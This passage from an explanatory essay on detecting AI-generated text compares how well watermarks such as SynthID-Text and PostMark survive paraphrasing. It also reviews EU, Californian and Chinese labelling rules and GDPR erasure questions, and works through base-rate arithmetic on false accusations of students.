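| BiMark | 97.9 → 59.9 | 98.4 → 70.9 | 99.8 → 87.3 | 100 → 98.4 |

All three recover as the text gets longer, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues predicted, but the length they need varies widely. SynthID-Text lost half its detections at 50 tokens and under three points at 300. The comparison seems fair to SynthID-Text, which beat the paper's own method at 100 and 200 tokens. Heavier rewriting would presumably reduce its detections further.

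The green-list results are harder to reconcile with the 2023 study. In that study, DIPPER's lightest rewriting lowered detection of the same kind of watermark by only three points at 300 tokens, but here light rewording without reordering lowered it by almost 29. Detection rates from one paper therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even with the same paraphraser. Rankings may be more consistent. *Watermark under Fire* (2024), a benchmark of ten watermarks including SynthID-Text, found the same order of robustness across models and datasets.

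Some recent results are much worse for watermarks. In *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026), DIPPER lowered the AUROC of one watermark on Llama-3 models by 49.2 points out of 100, to about the level of guessing. The authors' own method trains the model itself to write text that a detector recognises, and DIPPER lowered its AUROC by only 1.2 points. They suggest that the model learned habits of sentence structure and style that survive rewording, but they did not test this explanation.

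The choice of false positive rate still affects how well a watermark compares with its competitors, as it did in 2023. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tested its method on 500 texts at each of four DIPPER settings. At a 5% false positive rate, the method's detection rate was within 1.2 to 9 points of the best competitor's. At 1%, it generally trailed the strongest methods, especially on heavier rewrites.

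### Whether a 2023 paraphraser is still hard enough

DIPPER may never have been the hardest automated test for watermarks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 weakened the watermark more than DIPPER did in about 8 of 12 cases, across different kinds of text and models. They did not make a stronger claim because they had not tuned either program to each kind of text, and because GPT-3.5 had the advantage of leaving material out.

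*DMark* (2025) introduced watermarks for diffusion language models, which can generate tokens in any order. At a 1% false positive rate, its best method detected 83–88% of texts after a fifth of their tokens were randomly corrupted. It detected 72.6% after paraphrasing by DIPPER and 51.2% after a rewrite by GPT-5-nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. All four watermarks tested did worse against GPT-5-nano than against DIPPER. However, DIPPER ran at a light setting, so the gap might narrow or disappear at a heavier one.

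An attacker who knows something about the watermark is a more serious problem. Rastogi and Pruthi adapted DIPPER to use what they had inferred about each watermark from samples of watermarked text, and detection of both Unigram and SIR fell below 10%. Similarity in meaning dropped somewhat but mostly stayed above the level that Krishna and colleagues had counted as faithful. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had assumed an attacker who knows that a watermark exists but nothing about its rule. Unigram's 62.8% detection rate against ordinary DIPPER is therefore weak evidence of its security, because the fixed list that helps it survive rewording also makes it easy to learn.

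Another weakness of testing with a fixed paraphraser is that defenders can study it. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained models to turn a paraphrase back into something like the original before a detector scores it. Combined with a detector for paraphrased text, this method raised AUROC by an average of 22% across seven detectors. It worked because language models paraphrase in characteristic ways, and it also worked on paraphrasers the inversion models had not seen in training.

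Those characteristic ways can themselves make a text detectable. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, had an AUROC of 0.95 on unaltered machine text and 0.96 on paraphrased machine text. Paraphrasing every document before scoring it, as a defence, lowered the AUROC on unaltered text to 0.81, because the extra paraphrase masked the differences between human and machine writing with its own style.

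DIPPER remains useful because it is public and unchanging, so researchers can compare a watermark from 2026 with one from 2023. It is only a moderate test, so it can show that a watermark is weak but not that it is strong. Recent authors seem to treat it that way. *DenMark* (2026) ran DIPPER at four strengths alongside OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and an older paraphraser called Parrot. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.87 after DIPPER, then listed rewriting by Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open model, under "stronger" attacks.

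### PostMark

In *PostMark*, a later paper, Chang, Krishna and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead of DIPPER as the attacker, having it rewrite each text sentence by sentence. This made comparison easier because others had tested competing watermarks the same way, and it avoided the loss of content that occurs when GPT-3.5 rewrites a whole passage at once.

Most watermarks need access to the model's token probabilities, which companies are reluctant to share because competitors could use them to copy the model. PostMark works on finished text, so a third party can apply it. A program converts the text into a vector, as in retrieval, and compares it with a secret table that gives each of 3,266 common words a vector taken from an unrelated document. It selects the words with the closest vectors, then keeps those whose real meanings best suit the text. GPT-4o then rewrites the text to include them.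 In the standard version, the number of chosen words is 12% of the text's word count, or 30 for a 250-word answer.

The detector checks a text by repeating the procedure and measuring what share of the listed words, or close synonyms, appear in it. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should produce nearly the same vector, and so nearly the same list. Unlike retrieval, this method doesn't require storing past outputs.

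At a 1% false positive rate, paraphrasing lowered PostMark's detection rate from 96% to 65.7% on answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The green-list watermark's rate fell from 85.8% to 19%, and Unigram's from 98.6% to 31.8%. PostMark did worse than both on Wikipedia continuations by the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has no training as a chatbot. Its detection rate there after paraphrasing was 63.5%, compared with 74.8% for the green-list watermark and 93.4% for Unigram.

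The difference comes largely from how much choice the model has. The base model's average uncertainty on that task was 3.6 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among about 12 equally likely tokens. For the chatbot answering questions it was 1.3 bits, or between two and three tokens, which leaves few choices for the green list to influence. PostMark avoids this limit because it adds its words afterwards. Most people use chatbots, so its advantage there matters more than its losses on base models.

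However, part of PostMark's advantage may come from its longer texts. On the Wikipedia task, it expanded the chatbot's texts from an average of 251 tokens to 431, while the green-list watermark left them at about 235. By the square-root rule, the green-list watermark's z would have been about a third higher on texts as long as PostMark's.

The added words can also introduce claims that the original text did not make. In one example, a passage about an air force commander gained a sentence praising his "attention to detail", which the original had not mentioned. FActScore automatically estimates the share of claims in a generated biography that Wikipedia supports. PostMark lowered the score from 40.2% to 37.3%. The green-list watermark and Unigram lowered it by similar amounts, to 37.8% and 37.2%, so the problem is not peculiar to PostMark.

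Inserting fewer words helps factual accuracy but weakens detection. At half the standard rate, the FActScore was 38.3%, but in a separate test on GPT-4's text, detection after paraphrasing fell from 59.4% to 20.8%. At two and a half times the standard rate, detection reached 98%, but the results did worse when GPT-4 Turbo judged them. Two human readers found the standard version at least as good as the original in most of 20 comparisons and could not reliably pick out the inserted words. Chang and colleagues expected PostMark to do worse on pasted fragments and repeated paraphrasing, but did not test it on either.

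Researchers at Meta have since tried another way of marking finished text. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had an open model rephrase a whole document, applying an ordinary watermark as it generated the new text. This worked well on books and Wikipedia articles but poorly on computer code, where a small change can break the program. Larger models preserved meaning better but often gave one next token such a high probability that there was less room for a watermark. With the settings that gave the strongest marks on code, 90% of the programs rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter Llama still ran correctly, but the detector caught essentially none of them at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. With an 8-billion-parameter version, it caught 29% of the working programs, but only 71% of the programs still worked.

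## What laws and schools ask of detection

A watermark or a store of past outputs works only if the company running the model sets it up, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Krishna and colleagues therefore listed reasons for a company to do so. American and European officials were pressing for model output to be detectable, and several large providers had publicly promised to watermark theirs. Providers already kept copies of their models' output to monitor abuse, so a search service would need little new storage. If someone sued a provider over a malicious text, the provider could also search its store to show that its model had not written it.

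Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, made promises about AI at the White House in July 2023. The promises were weaker for text than they looked, because the clause on watermarking covered only "audio or visual content".

In court, a search that finds nothing clears the provider only if its records are complete and the court trusts the company to search them honestly. The records can also help the other side. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, and a company with that experience may prefer to keep fewer records.

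### Privacy and the right to erasure

Chatbots often repeat what users tell them, so a store of outputs contains names, illnesses and business secrets. Someone who can query the store can submit guesses and learn whether it holds similar text. Krishna and his co-authors acknowledged this risk and suggested precautions. A provider could admit only trusted users, such as college teachers, who agree not to misuse the service. It could also limit the number of queries, strip private details from the store, and answer yes or no without showing the matching text.

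The last precaution protects other users but disadvantages the accused student. A matching document would be unusually good evidence, because the teacher and the student could both read it and judge whether the essay derives from it. If they see only a "yes", neither can tell whether the essay is a paraphrase or happens to cover the same subject.

Students could also ask the provider to erase their chats. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have personal data erased in certain circumstances. Krishna and his co-authors argued that detection is "a sufficient cause to temporarily override GDPR deletion requests". They thought detection could fall under the exceptions for freedom of expression and information and for legal claims, and possibly in future under the exception for legal obligations.

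All three exceptions are in Article 17(3), but each applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary for the stated purpose. The exception for freedom of expression is a poor fit, since a company doesn't need its users' old chats to publish or inform. The exception for legal claims suits a dispute over a particular text, but it is much harder to justify keeping everyone's chats in case somebody sues.

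The third exception applies only if an EU or national law obliges the company to process the data. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to make generated text detectable, but the code of practice written to help them comply makes logging and fingerprinting optional, according to a summary by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. Logging is close to what Krishna and his co-authors proposed, and while it remains optional, a provider can hardly claim that the law requires it to keep a store.

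Krishna and his coauthors could have made a better argument. Under the GDPR, a company that holds data on the basis of its "legitimate interests" can continue after a user objects if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the user's interests. Preventing fraud might qualify if the store were secure and the company kept each text only briefly. In the precedent Krishna and his coauthors cite, OpenAI kept deleted chats for only 30 days in 2023 to monitor abuse. But that is shorter than a school term, so a teacher marking in June would find no trace of an essay generated in April.

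WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, doubts that the GDPR gives enough protection even where no one stores the text. It raised this objection to a draft of the EU code, mainly over the signed metadata that providers attach to files.

### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, and that deadline has passed. The duty also applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

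The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article doesn't mention paraphrasing or set a detection rate that a mark must still reach after the text is rewritten. It also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A spelling checker clearly fits this exception, but a paraphraser fits less well because it replaces much of the wording, even though it keeps the meaning.

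The details are in a voluntary code, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes as a way for companies to show they comply. Most content needs two layers of marking, usually signed metadata and a watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that free-form text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and that texts under 200 tokens need no watermark at all. That threshold is low for the current technology, because the *BiMark* tests showed that even light paraphrasing badly weakens some watermarks at that length.

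PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that the code acknowledges watermarks are less reliable in shorter passages of text, and that it lets providers limit the text detector to verified experts, such as police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Another law firm, PLMJ, describes this restriction as mandatory. Teachers, the trusted users whom Krishna and his co-authors had in mind, are not among the examples, although educational institutions appear in a separate list of bodies entitled to unlimited free checks. A student who wanted to test an essay before handing it in would probably have no access.

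Providers must delete any text submitted for checking as soon as the check ends. The Commission's guidelines also say that marking concerns how a text was produced, not who produced it, so providers should not process information about the creator when marking text. A watermark can therefore link an essay to a company's model without linking it to a student's account.

Under the Act, organisations that publish machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose the text's origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Students have no such duty when they hand in homework, so any rule against machine-written homework has to come from the school.

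### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio but not in text, so it does not help someone checking an essay. It applies to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. These companies must also offer a free tool that recognises the disclosures. The disclosures must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible, which is a stricter standard of robustness than the EU's. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date from January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU duty began.

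China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. They require many services to put a visible notice in generated text or beside it on the screen. Providers must also record a file's origin in its metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and label any that contain it, and users must declare machine-made content when they post it.

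None of this requires a mark in the wording itself, so the label can disappear when someone copies a paragraph into a new document. The Chinese rules prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or from supplying tools for doing so. That may deter companies from selling such tools openly, but it does not help a teacher recognise a rewritten essay.

### Who watermarks text

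Google is the best-documented case. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found that users rated those with the SynthID-Text watermark about the same as those without it. In 2025, Google announced a detector that checks text, images, audio and video for Google's own watermarks, and offered journalists and researchers early access.

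OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had built a text watermark but had not released it. The company described the method as highly accurate and resistant to local paraphrasing, but weaker when another model reworded the whole text. It also worried that a watermark would stigmatise people who use chatbots to write in a second language.

The EU rules have changed the incentives since then. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the code's section for providers. They agreed to watermark longer texts and provide a detector. Signing doesn't prove that a particular chatbot's answers carry a watermark today, or show how well the watermark survives rewriting. The code also gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until they do, someone checking a suspicious text may have to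 try each company's detector.

### Ten thousand essays

Most schools rely on commercial detectors that examine only the text. How likely a flag is to be correct depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them machine-written, and uses a detector with a 1% false positive rate. The detector will wrongly flag 90 of the 9,000 honest essays, regardless of how many machine-written ones it catches.

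| Detector and text | Machine essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, after DIPPER (57.2%) | 572 | 90 | 14% |
| DetectGPT, after DIPPER (4.6%) | 46 | 90 | 66% |

The detection rates come from the 2023 tests on GPT2-XL's Wikipedia text, and the example assumes that every student who cheated used DIPPER at its strongest setting. With the second detector, a flagged student is more likely to be honest than to have cheated.

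The general rule is

odds of cheating after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Here the odds that an essay is machine-written are 1 to 9 before any check. A flag from the watermark detector multiplies those odds by 57.2, raising them to about 6.4 to 1, while a flag from DetectGPT multiplies them by 4.6, raising them to about 1 to 2. If just 100 of the 10,000 essays were machine-written, even the watermark detector would produce 57 correct flags and 99 false ones.

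Current detectors do far better on unaltered text. At the rates that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon in 2026, the university would catch 970 of the 1,000 machine-written essays and wrongly flag about one honest student. But if the essays had been run through humanizers, the commercial detectors in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* would catch fewer than 40. A university with a good detector may therefore accuse very few innocent students but mostly catch those who did not try to hide that a machine wrote their essays.

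Honest students who polish their English with software are at greater risk of being falsely flagged. If 1,000 of the 9,000 used a paraphraser, the worst rate in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, 20%, would add about 200 false flags. Whether those flags are really false depends on the school's rules, which often permit grammar tools without defining how much rewriting counts as grammar correction.

False flags also accumulate. A student who submits 40 essays over a degree, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, has a 33% chance of at least one. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one essay because of the student's style will tend to flag others.

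### False accusations

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because they treated predictable wording as a sign of a machine, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller stock of common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%.

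That result does not hold for every detector. *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found no bias against non-native speakers in detectors trained on essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. This is probably largely because the training essays came from the same kind of writers as the essays used to test the detectors. Commercial products also vary widely. Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared several in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, and only Pangram kept false positives to 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch machine text. A school therefore needs results for its own product and students, since an average across detectors is of little use to it.

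Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added a detector in 2023 and claimed a false positive rate below 1% for documents it judged to be more than 20% machine-written. Vanderbilt University turned the detector off that August. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 false flags. Turnitin advises against using the score as the only basis for action against a student.

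Some universities did not follow that advice. Australia's ABC News reported in 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% involving AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. A dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent, and not every referral began with the detector. But students who were cleared had still been investigated, some for months.

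The EU's AI Act classes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students "during tests" as high-risk. These systems will have to meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight from 2 December 2027, after a 2026 amendment postponed the deadline. It isn't obvious that an essay written at home counts as a test.

### Experienced readers

Some people can identify machine-written text well without software. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), two of whom were Krishna's co-authors on the 2023 study, hired readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them machine-written. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing misjudged only one article when they decided by majority vote. They beat most of the commercial and open-source detectors tested, even though some of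 the machine-written articles had been paraphrased or humanized. Readers who seldom used chatbots did little better than chance.

The successful readers noticed stock vocabulary. They also noticed formality, lack of originality and overly tidy explanations, which rewording does not easily remove. They could explain their decisions, which gives an accused student specific reasons to respond to instead of only a score.

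Still, this result should not give a teacher much confidence. It comes from a panel of five selected readers, which one tired lecturer with 80 essays may not match. The human-written articles came from professional publications, not from students. There were only 150 of these articles, so even if the panel had misclassified none of them, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 2%. Newer models may also produce fewer of the patterns that made older models' text recognizable.

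### When errors are tolerable

A detector can be good enough for one job and unacceptable for another. Suppose the 10,000 texts are web pages collected to train a model, and the company wants to remove the machine-written ones. The detector with the 57.2% detection rate would delete 572 of those and 90 human pages. The machine-written share would fall from 10% to under 5%, and the company would lose 1% of the human writing. It doesn't need to be sure about any single page. It should still check whose pages it is losing, because a detector that mistakes second-language English for machine text would remove those writers from the training data. A spam filter can tolerate similar mistakes, provided that the recipient can recover messages from the spam folder.

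Punishing someone requires confidence about that person, and a detector's performance over thousands of texts provides only part of it. A teacher can reasonably respond to a flag by looking at drafts and the document's editing history, or by asking the student to talk through the argument. These checks use evidence that paraphrasing doesn't change, and they give an honest student a way to answer the charge. They also take time, so a school that runs a detector on 10,000 essays has to decide beforehand how many such conversations its staff can hold.
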